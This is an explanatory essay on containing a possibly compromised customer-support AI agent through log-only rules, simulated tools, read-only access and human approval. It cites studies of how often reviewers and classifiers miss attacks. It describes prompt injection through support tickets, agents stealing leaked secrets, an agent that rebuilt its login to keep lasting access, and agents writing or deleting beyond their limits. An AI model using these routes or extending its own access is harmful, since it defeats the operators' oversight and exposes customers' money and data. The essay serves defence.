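While watching the agent, the shop can test a stricter rule. The tool gateway checks each call against the rule and records whether it would have refused the call, but lets it through either way. Suppose the rule refuses refunds above $50, and in one day the gateway marks 14 of 200 refunds. If 13 of those were for ordinary furniture orders and one was suspicious, enforcing the rule would have held up 13 honest customers to stop one payment. The shop can then raise the limit or have staff handle the larger refunds.

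Some current products can record what a rule would have blocked without enforcing it. AWS has a log-only setting for policies on the tool gateway of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Microsoft Entra has a report-only setting for its sign-in rules, but those rules apply when a program asks for access. The setting can therefore show that a rule would have locked the agent out, but not which refunds the lockout would have prevented.

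A log-only run doesn't show how the agent would respond to an enforced refusal. It might give up, ask a colleague or try another tool. The run also doesn't record a thief who bypasses the gateway. A hurried reader may think a log entry marked "denied" means the action was blocked, when the money has in fact gone. It would be best to run the rule in log-only mode for a few weeks before any incident, when there is time to read the results and no theft is under way.

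### Simulated tools

The shop can also replace real tools with stand-ins that return harmless answers. When the agent calls the refund tool, the stand-in reports that the refund went through, but no money moves. Staff can then see how far the agent would have gone in following a poisoned ticket. MI9, a proposed framework for controlling agents while they run, includes both monitoring and simulation of this kind.

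Simulating a tool stretches the definition of observation, since the agent loses the real tool even though its software still accepts the call. It also makes the agent useless for real customers, because it will tell them their orders have been refunded when they haven't. The sensible arrangement is to run a copy of the agent on the suspicious ticket, with every tool simulated and no working credentials, while the original stays in whatever mode the incident requires. The simulated tools need to return plausible data, because a model that receives an obviously fake account record may behave differently.

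A defender who wants to deceive a thief with a copied credential needs decoys where the thief will search. One kind is a honeytoken, a planted credential that gives no access and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*, a Japanese summary of a Microsoft report, lists honeytokens among the recommended defences against attacking agents, along with servers that respond very slowly and false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. Microsoft found that decoys reduced attack traffic and gave accurate alerts, though it sells a deception product.

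Attacking agents are likely to find planted credentials, or honeytokens. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, placed nine secrets in a simulated code repository and ran an agent against it. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. However, the model declined to use what it found, so a honeytoken would not have raised an alarm, because it does so only when someone uses it.

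### The ARTEX intrusion

The agent in GitGuardian's test ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. An operator gives ARTEX a goal in plain language, and its AI agents plan and carry out the attack. A user called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups were using it within weeks.

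Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in. In the fastest case, an agent searched public code, found a leaked secret and signed in to Microsoft Entra ID as the application it belonged to. According to Help Net Security, the agent was pulling data from the victim's Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search began. When one batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected the version without human help and was succeeding about 28 seconds later.

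Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) rightly cautions that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Sources disagree about which tool was used, though the victim had the same few minutes either way. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general, while Help Net Security places it in an ARTEX campaign. In its summary, Microsoft names ARTEX as the tool used for the GitHub searches, but after that it refers only to agents acting for the attackers.

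The AI agent belonged to the attacker, and the stolen secret belonged to an ordinary application, but an attacker could use a key leaked from the shop's support agent in the same way. The victim had less than the full five minutes to respond, because nothing reached its systems until the sign-in. The sign-in was valid, so alarms for failed logins would not have gone off. The first clear sign was probably the batch of failed vault requests, and an alert on those would have left about 28 seconds before the agent got through. A person could hardly read the alert in that time, let alone decide what to do, so only an automatic block could have acted soon enough.

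Other intrusions were slower but still left little time for a team that plans to watch first and decide later. Google reported a case in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The FBI warned of ARTEX intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours.

### Watching an intruder to learn the scope

Some responders nevertheless argue for leaving a known intruder in place for a while. An intruder who loses one credential learns that the defender has noticed, and may switch to another that the defender doesn't know about. By watching, the defender can learn whom to warn and find every stolen credential and every machine involved, then shut them all off together.

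Amazon's work on ARTEX shows that watching attackers' agents can reveal their targets. The agents had spent about a month stealing keys for AI models and using them to pay for further thefts. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers, which looked like popular services for reaching AI models. The requests contained the agents' working records, including the names of hundreds of targets. Amazon warned customers who might be affected, although the attackers had not necessarily breached every target.

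But Amazon was watching its own decoys, which held nothing of value. A shop that watches a thief use its real payment key loses money while it learns. The losses can be large even when only model access is stolen: Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, or about $70 a minute.

The scope can also grow while the defender is measuring it. In one organisation hit through ConnectWise, Huntress saw an application add itself to the top administrator role. The intruders also added new secrets set to expire in 2028. Each such addition gives them another way back in after the victim revokes the original credential. Help Net Security therefore advises teams to check for new keys, accounts and role assignments after a rotation. Waiting gives the intruders time to add more.

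Watching made more sense against patient human intruders who moved quietly over weeks. Current attack agents work quickly and leave a great deal in the logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says they "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later tools may be quieter. For now, a victim with good logs can learn much of the scope of an attack after closing the access. Once the shop has confirmed a theft, it should cut off the stolen credential and continue the investigation from its logs and decoys. If it suspects that the thief holds several keys, it may be worth taking a few minutes to prepare to revoke them all at once, but not a few days.

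### When observation is defensible

Observation is easiest to defend when the evidence is weak, the agent's actions are reversible, and the operator can detect and stop harm before it becomes serious. Weak evidence alone isn't enough. Suppose the shop puts the chance of a theft at 5 per cent, and a thief could issue one $40 refund a second. In ten minutes of watching, the shop could lose $24,000 to 600 refunds, and a 5 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $1,200. Pausing refunds for ten minutes costs almost nothing, because customers can wait, so the shop should pause them even though the alarm is probably false.

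If the provider caps refunds under this credential at $500 a day, the expected loss falls to at most $25, and watching the agent becomes reasonable.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. Staff can correct a wrong label on a ticket the next morning, but they can't recall a customer list once someone has copied it. An agent that only sorts tickets is therefore a much better candidate for observation than one whose key can export every past transaction, even if neither has yet done anything obviously wrong.

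Detection is fast enough only if the whole exposure time is shorter than the time a thief needs to do serious damage. Stopping an agent that can correct its own errors in 28 seconds requires an automatic trigger, because without one the person watching would mostly be recording the loss. The shop could set a trigger to block refunds as soon as the provider logs a refund with no matching tool call.

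## Read-only operation

The shop might choose read-only operation after finding that forty delivery addresses changed overnight for no known reason. The agent can still look up accounts for staff while they investigate, and no more addresses change. How well the mode works depends on where the shop removes the agent's write access, and on whether the danger is someone altering the data or copying it.

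### Removing the right to write

The strongest method is to change what the target system permits. The shop can create two logins for the agent in its customer database, one that can read and write and one that can only read. In an incident, the shop gives the agent's software the read-only login and cancels the other. If a poisoned ticket then leads the model to try to change an address, the database rejects the change, whichever tool the request came through.

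Supabase, a hosted database service, offers something close to this. Its MCP server, a program that presents the database to agents as a set of tools, has a read-only mode that runs the agent's queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user. However, this mode is set in the web address that the agent's software calls, so anyone who can edit that address can turn it off. The token may not block writes either, because Supabase tells customers who register their own OAuth app to grant write access to every scope for now. A thief with such a token could presumably connect without the read-only setting.

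PostgreSQL can also make a single transaction read-only (a transaction is a group of commands that succeed or fail together). According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, such a transaction cannot insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, create or drop anything, or change permissions. But this only helps if the agent cannot start an ordinary transaction. Datadog Security Labs found a way to escape the read-only transaction in one Postgres MCP server. An attacker who did this still couldn't write to the database if the login itself had no write permission.

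The shop can instead remove the write scopes from the agent's next token, but the old token keeps its scopes until it expires or the shop revokes it. The MCP server from GitHub (2026) handles reduced scopes differently depending on the type of token. With a classic personal access token, it hides the tools that the token's scopes don't permit. With a newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls that the token doesn't permit. With OAuth on the remote server, it requests further scopes as they are needed. This is convenient in normal operation, but during an incident an employee who sees a request for write access may grant it.

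A scope also offers protection only if the receiving system checks it. A developer note from the database company Neon, reproduced in Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix*, describes a fault in the company's MCP server, which ignored token scopes and offered agents with read-only tokens every tool, including those that write. Neon has fixed the fault.

The easiest method is to hide the write tools. If the refund tool isn't on the list the model receives, the model will seldom try to call it. But hiding a tool doesn't block it unless the server also refuses calls to it. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test in which the tester called a hidden tool for creating repositories, and GitHub's server replied that no such tool existed.

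That protection still depends on the server's code working properly. A bug report on GitHub describes a version of the same server that ignored its read-only setting in one mode and carried out writes when the token allowed them. A GitHub maintainer proposed a fix that follows a good rule: the server works out the permitted tools once, at startup, and later requests can only narrow that set.

Hiding a tool can also take effect late. Since July 2026, MCP servers have had to state how long software may keep a copy of the tool list (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The specification's example is five minutes, during which the shop's software might still offer the refund tool to the model.

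| Method | What refuses the write | Effect on a thief with the old credential |
|---|---|---|
| Remove write rights from the existing login or role | Target system | Stops writes |
| Switch the agent to a read-only login | Target system | None until the shop cancels the old login |
| Remove write scopes from the next token | Target system, if it checks scopes | None until the old token expires or the shop revokes it |
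| Refuse write tools at the tool server | Tool server | None if the thief can go around the server |
| Leave write tools off the list | Nothing | None |

The shop should use the first method where it can, and also hide the write tools so the model doesn't waste time on calls that will fail.

### What a read-only label is worth

To hide the write tools, software has to know which ones they are. MCP servers can attach labels, called annotations, to their tools. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. A March post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels, all of them optional:

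| Label | Question | Assumed answer if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The server's developers write these labels and the protocol doesn't check them, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how software could use a label that might be false. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers write in their post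 that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that anything that has to be true belongs in the authorisation layer or a similar control.

GitHub's read-only mode relies on these labels. Classmethod found in the code that the server keeps a tool only if it has annotations and its readOnlyHint is true. An unlabelled tool is therefore removed, which is safe but may deprive the agent of some useful reads. A write tool wrongly labelled as read-only stays available, and only the token's permissions can stop it. GitHub writes both the tools and the labels, so the risk is accidental mislabelling. Classmethod recommends combining the mode with a fine-grained token. According to the maintainers' post, about 17 per cent of users turn the mode on.

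Labels can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. During an incident, the shop could also postpone all connector updates.

A tool that fetches web pages can accurately be labeled read-only because it normally changes nothing, but it can still send customer data to an attacker's website by including the data in the web address it requests. The openWorldHint label covers this risk, but a filter that checks only readOnlyHint leaves the tool available. A Model Context Protocol interest group is still assessing whether the four labels are adequate.

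### The support agent in read-only mode

Suppose the shop has switched its agent to read-only, and a customer writes that order 1182 never came. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the account and finds that the courier lost the parcel. Normally it would refund $40 and tell the customer, but now it drafts a reply and a refund request, and both wait in a queue.

An agent that saves drafts in the helpdesk system needs write access there, and the same access might let it send messages or edit tickets. It is safer for the agent's software to take the draft from the model's output and put it in a separate queue, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or release them. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar separation in GitHub's agentic workflows, where the MCP server runs read-only and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the writes.

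The shop also needs to tell the model that refunds have changed. If the shop just removes the refund tool, a call to it produces an "unknown tool" error, and according to the MCP specification, models are less likely to recover from errors of this kind. The shop could instead offer a tool that adds a refund to the queue and returns a message explaining that staff will review it, so the agent can draft an accurate reply to the customer. Without that message, the agent may write that the money is on its way, and the customer will write again when it doesn't arrive.

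The mode preserves much of the agent's value, because finding the order and writing the reply take longer than pressing a button. But every refund now needs staff time. If refunds arrive faster than staff can release them, a backlog builds up:

backlog = (refunds arriving per day − refunds released per day) × days

One employee can check and release 120 of the 200 refunds that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 240 after three days. If the agent then resumes handling new refunds, the employee needs another two days to clear the old ones. A second employee would have prevented the backlog, since the two could release 240 a day.

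The queue also becomes less accurate as it ages. A late parcel may arrive. A customer tired of waiting may persuade another employee to issue the refund, or ask the bank to reverse the payment.

### Releasing queued actions

Read-only operation can be most dangerous when it ends. Suppose a poisoned ticket contains an instruction to refund every order on an account, and the agent queues 30 refunds of $40. No money moves while the mode lasts. If the shop then replaces the credential, declares the incident over and releases the whole queue, it pays out $1,200, so the read-only mode has only delayed the loss. The payments also look more legitimate than before, because they go out under a clean credential after an apparent review.

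Every entry in the queue dates from the incident, so the shop should treat them all as suspect until it knows the cause. If a credential was stolen, the agent's drafts may not have been affected, in which case most of the queue is probably sound. If someone planted instructions in a ticket, the shop needs to find every session that read the ticket and check the agent's long-term memory for the same instructions.

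It is safer to keep the customers' tickets and throw away the agent's drafts. Once the shop has removed the planted text, it can run each ticket through an agent with a new session and no old memory. The extra model usage usually costs little compared with false refunds. Comparing the new result with the old draft can also help staff find other affected tickets. But a refund may be wrong even if the two match, because both agents may have followed an instruction that nobody noticed.

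Before each payment, the software should check the current state of the order:

- whether anyone has already refunded it
- whether the parcel has since arrived
- whether the customer's bank has reversed the payment
- whether the amount still matches the order

A connection failure can also cause a refund to be paid twice. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, software cannot resume a broken response and has to send the request again with a new request number. If the refund went through before the connection broke, the second request could pay the customer again. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund its own permanent number and using a payment provider that refuses to pay the same number twice. Without this safeguard, the software should look up the refund at the provider before trying again.

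Refunds the agent sent to the provider before the switch to read-only never enter the shop's queue, so staff have to cancel them separately.

### What the agent can still reach

OpenAI's guide suggests three measures of the risk from an agent. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with security controls in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can cause before an independent person or system must make another decision.

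For the support agent, they come out roughly like this:

| Measure | Normal operation | Read-only operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Tickets, customer accounts, refunds, messages | Tickets, customer accounts, the draft queue |
| Effective blast radius | False refunds, altered records, disclosed data | Disclosed data, bad drafts that staff release |
| Maximum completed effect | A refund on every order | A copy of every customer record in the agent's session |

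The first two measures improve, but the agent can still reach the same data as before. OpenAI illustrates the problem with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits sending, but it does not undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or prevent disclosure by another route open to the agent. By the time an employee rejects a draft, the record may already be in the agent's logs and memory, and the model provider may have processed it. An employee who checks 120 drafts a day could also miss another customer's phone number in one of them.

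The maximum completed effect is the most useful of the three for choosing a containment mode, because it separates what an agent can propose from what it can finish alone. But it is reliable only if the decision to approve a proposal is truly independent. If an employee releases 240 queued refunds without reading them, the agent can in practice still issue refunds.

The authorisation company Permit is less cautious about reading. Its blog post *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling* rates listing and reading as low risk and drafting a change as medium risk. Permit was mainly writing about agents that investigate faults in cloud systems, where reading a performance log is fairly harmless. OpenAI's caution is more appropriate for a database of customers' names and addresses, because disclosure may be permanent.

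### Harm through reading

In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack in a situation very close to the shop's. According to MCP Directory, a developer's agent read support tickets through Supabase's MCP server, and one ticket contained instructions for the model. The agent followed them, reading a table of secret tokens and writing the contents into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. The agent's credential bypassed row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows each user can see.

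A read-only login would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but not from reading them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already named three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate externally. In his view, read-only mode removes the third here, because the agent can no longer pass data to the attacker through the database. He still considers the remaining risk enormous, since the agent may have other tools that can send data out.

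Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* largely agrees and names prompt injection as the company's main concern, even in read-only mode. Supabase says no customer has reported a data leak through its MCP server. The demonstration proves that the attack works but doesn't show how common it is.

The shop can reduce this harm by narrowing what the agent can read. A read-only login might cover only the tables for orders and customers, and only the rows that belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. The shop can also limit the number of lookups. If it has 200,000 customers and a thief with a read-only credential can look up ten a second, the thief can copy the whole database in about five and a half hours. With a limit of 1,000 lookups a day under that credential, copying it would take 200 days. The database has to enforce the limit, because a thief may bypass the tool server. The limit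 doesn't protect a particular customer whom the thief wants to find.

The read-only restriction applies only to the agent's own credential, so an agent that finds another secret, such as an administrator's password in an old ticket, could regain full write access. GitGuardian's test with planted secrets suggests that this risk is realistic. Read-only mode therefore still requires filtering secrets out of tool output and blocking unlisted destinations at the gateway.

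Some requests that look like reads can also change data. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command normally shows how the database would run another command. With the ANALYZE option, it also runs that command, so using EXPLAIN ANALYZE on a DELETE deletes the rows. A filter that checks only the first word of a request could let this through. PostgreSQL rejects it in a read-only transaction, which is another reason to enforce the restriction in the database.

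Web requests are harder to classify, because the effect of visiting an address depends on the website. A visit may confirm a subscription or approve a change, and the site's owner can record any data contained in the address. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (September 2026) reports that researchers found messages on outside websites from OpenAI agents that had apparently been allowed only to read the web. An agent in read-only mode should therefore have no general web access. If its work requires outside pages, the gateway can permit a short list of sites, such as the courier's tracking page.

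### Where the mode fits

Read-only operation fits best when the threat is damage to records. The Codex subagent that deleted most of a user's home directory could not have done so if the operating system had given it only read access. Read-only operation also lets the shop with forty altered addresses stop the changes within minutes, compare the records with a backup and keep the agent available for lookups. This works even if the shop doesn't yet know whether a thief or the agent made the changes, as long as it removes write rights at the database for every credential involved.

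Read-only operation does not prevent data theft. The shop's original payment key could export every past transaction, and a read-only version might still be able to. To stop the theft, the shop has to cut off the data by blocking the account lookup or disconnecting the database from the agent. In its guidance on AI incidents, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests disabling tools or switching to read-only ones when an agent misuses its tools, but disabling the affected connector or data source when data may have leaked.

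Read-only operation also does not protect against the theft of model access. The thief who used METR's key did not need to change any records.

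## Human approval of sensitive actions

Suppose the shop has replaced its payment key and removed a poisoned ticket, but isn't sure it has found every planted instruction. Read-only operation would leave every refund to employees, whereas human approval lets the agent issue refunds again once a person has allowed each one. This preserves more of the agent's work, provided that reviewers have time to check each request and can tell good requests from bad ones. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that people often can't tell the difference.

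### One refund, step by step

The agent reads a ticket about a lost parcel and proposes a refund of $80 on order 1182. The tool gateway holds the call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and its arguments to a policy engine, a separate program that permits the call, refuses it or asks a person to approve it.

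*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses execution when the agent is about to use a sensitive tool and resumes it after explicit approval. The system can also be configured to approve automatically, so an operator should check that setting before relying on the pause.

The reviewer sees the exact refund, including the order, the amount and the card to be credited. Approval should permit only that refund, and only once. The gateway can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the approved arguments, attaching the real credential only to a request that matches, and then deleting the approval. Microsoft's single-use placeholder credentials would suit this well.

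A single approval can easily give an agent much more than one-time access. In an early test at Microsoft, the Azure SRE Agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new access and refresh tokens for reuse, which gave it lasting access.

Both the request and the approval should expire. The shop might drop a request that nobody answers within two hours, and cancel an approval that the agent doesn't use within five minutes, because the parcel may turn up in the meantime. If nobody answers, the gateway must refuse the action, because otherwise an attacker only has to wait until the reviewers go home.

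The gateway should also refuse calls if it breaks down. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a research gate that does the opposite. If its own code fails, it lets the call through to avoid blocking good calls by mistake. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but during an incident a shop can accept paying a refund a day late.

The agent may change a call after the reviewer has approved it, say from $80 to $800. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, therefore tie each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw, and check again if the arguments change. The tool can also change, so the gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description at approval time.

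A refusal should also apply to other actions that would have much the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If a reviewer refuses the $80 refund, the gateway should also hold two $40 refunds on the same order, or a store credit for the same amount.

### Evidence that the agent did not write

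An agent that has believed a fake shop policy in a support ticket can give a sincere and convincing reason for a bad refund. So the approval screen should show the order details from the shop's database, the delivery status from the courier and earlier refunds from the payment provider. The agent's explanation may help the reviewer find the relevant facts, but it isn't evidence that the refund is justified.

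In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV steered a recruitment assistant towards a candidate. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted participants at the suspicious output raised this to 25 per cent. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants. Nobody had told the participants to look for an attack, so reviewers who know about an incident should do better.

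A reviewer may also need more than an accurate description of the action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

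They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
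| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, because the adjusted 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers wrongly approved it 7 out of 30 times with each of the two most detailed screens.

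The evidence shown to the reviewer should come from a recorder that the agent can't edit. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and ignores the agent's own account. When it blocked actions without a reviewer, harmful actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. But the monitor needs complete records. With partial records, blocking everything uncertain cut completed harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent.

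Ordinary prompts are much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

### Review capacity

Suppose the agent makes 600 writes a day, counting messages and ticket edits as well as refunds, and a careful review takes four minutes:

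600 × 4 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

Approving every write would take five employees a full working day. If only a tenth of the writes are sensitive, approval takes 60 × 4 = 240 minutes, or four hours, which one employee can manage. Whether the shop can use this mode therefore depends largely on which actions count as sensitive.

Four minutes is much longer than the 38.6 seconds that volunteers took per request with the detailed log. At the volunteers' speed, one person could review all 600 writes in about 6.4 hours, but the volunteers approved a third of the unsafe requests. A reviewer needs more time to open the order and check with the courier.

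Automated checks can shorten the queue. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a first checker flagged 26.5 per cent of harmless calls, and a second automated reviewer reduced this to 17.5 per cent. The attack success rate was 4.1 per cent, no higher than before. If the same rates held for 600 harmless writes at the shop, staff would review 105 instead of 159, saving 3.6 hours a day.

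The operator can also restrict the agent's environment so that fewer actions need human approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a sandbox that confined writes to the user's workspace and denied network access by default cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

Sending every action to a person for approval could be less safe than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent 64 per cent of actions. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and no human took part, so the shop can't use them to work out its own limit.

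In the simulation, when the system escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, an attacker got a malicious request approved 40 per cent of the time by putting 50 harmless ones ahead of it. This attack would take little effort against the shop, since someone could open 50 tickets in an afternoon. The shop can limit how many requests one customer may have in the queue and make the rest wait.

### The 93 per cent approval figure

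Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

An approval rate doesn't measure how often users make the wrong decision, so a high rate doesn't prove that approval fails, though people often cite it as proof. Suppose a user approves 930 of 1,000 prompts, ten of which are dangerous. The approval rate is 93 per cent whether the user refused all ten dangerous prompts and 60 harmless ones, or approved all ten and refused 70 harmless ones.

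Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that people approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison offers some support for that reading, but a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, so some approvals are probably habit.

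In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

A miss rate of 86 per cent is very high for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. It could exaggerate the problem, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, I would be surprised if low stakes explained all of the misses.

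In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. That looks far better than the coding result, but the task was easier in one respect, because each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Without that call, the same group blocked about 68 per cent of the overreach.

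Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. A group with an automated reviewer saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach, possibly because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of them and then approved two thirds of the overreach it was asked about.

### Whether an incident keeps reviewers alert

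Microsoft objects that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". For now, though, its own agent in production can read freely but needs approval to write and is blocked from deleting. Microsoft is building a guard that would score each operation, its target and the evidence for it, then let low-risk changes through.

This is a fair complaint about everyday use. The usual reply is that incidents are short and people pay more attention when they know something is wrong. The shop's agent also still finds the order and prepares the refund, so the reviewer does much less than the whole job.

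The evidence that people pay closer attention after a visible failure is weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent whose work sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the numbers are small. Overall, participants who had already encountered a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't.

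They were also usually confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of such cases where they gave a rating. A reviewer's assurance that the refunds look fine is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Incidents can also be long, since Nelson and colleagues report that recovery can take weeks or months. With 60 requests a day, a single reviewer would review more than 50 on the first day. Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty by the time they reached 50. Reviews spread over a day may tire people less than prompts in one coding session, but the shop should still rotate reviewers. It could also test them with a few fake requests for bad refunds, which would pay nothing even if someone approved them. If reviewers miss most of the fakes, the shop should stop relying on approval.

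### Automated approval

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode is one such reviewer, and Anthropic has published an unusual amount about how it works.

Simple rules first allow safe actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. Every other action goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow it. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

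The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Human reviewers might also benefit from not seeing this material.

| Test of auto mode | Result |
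|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls inside Anthropic, earlier version | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, earlier version | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, earlier version | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers, August 2026 | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, August 2026 | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

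In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so for commands like these, a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier is effective, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average with the safeguards off. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

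During an incident, an operator might prefer the stricter first stage. On its own, it missed 6.6 per cent of the overstepping cases instead of 17 per cent, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. If these rates carry over from coding to customer support, the shop would get up to 51 false alarms among 600 writes. A person would need up to 3.4 hours to check them all, which is manageable for a few days.

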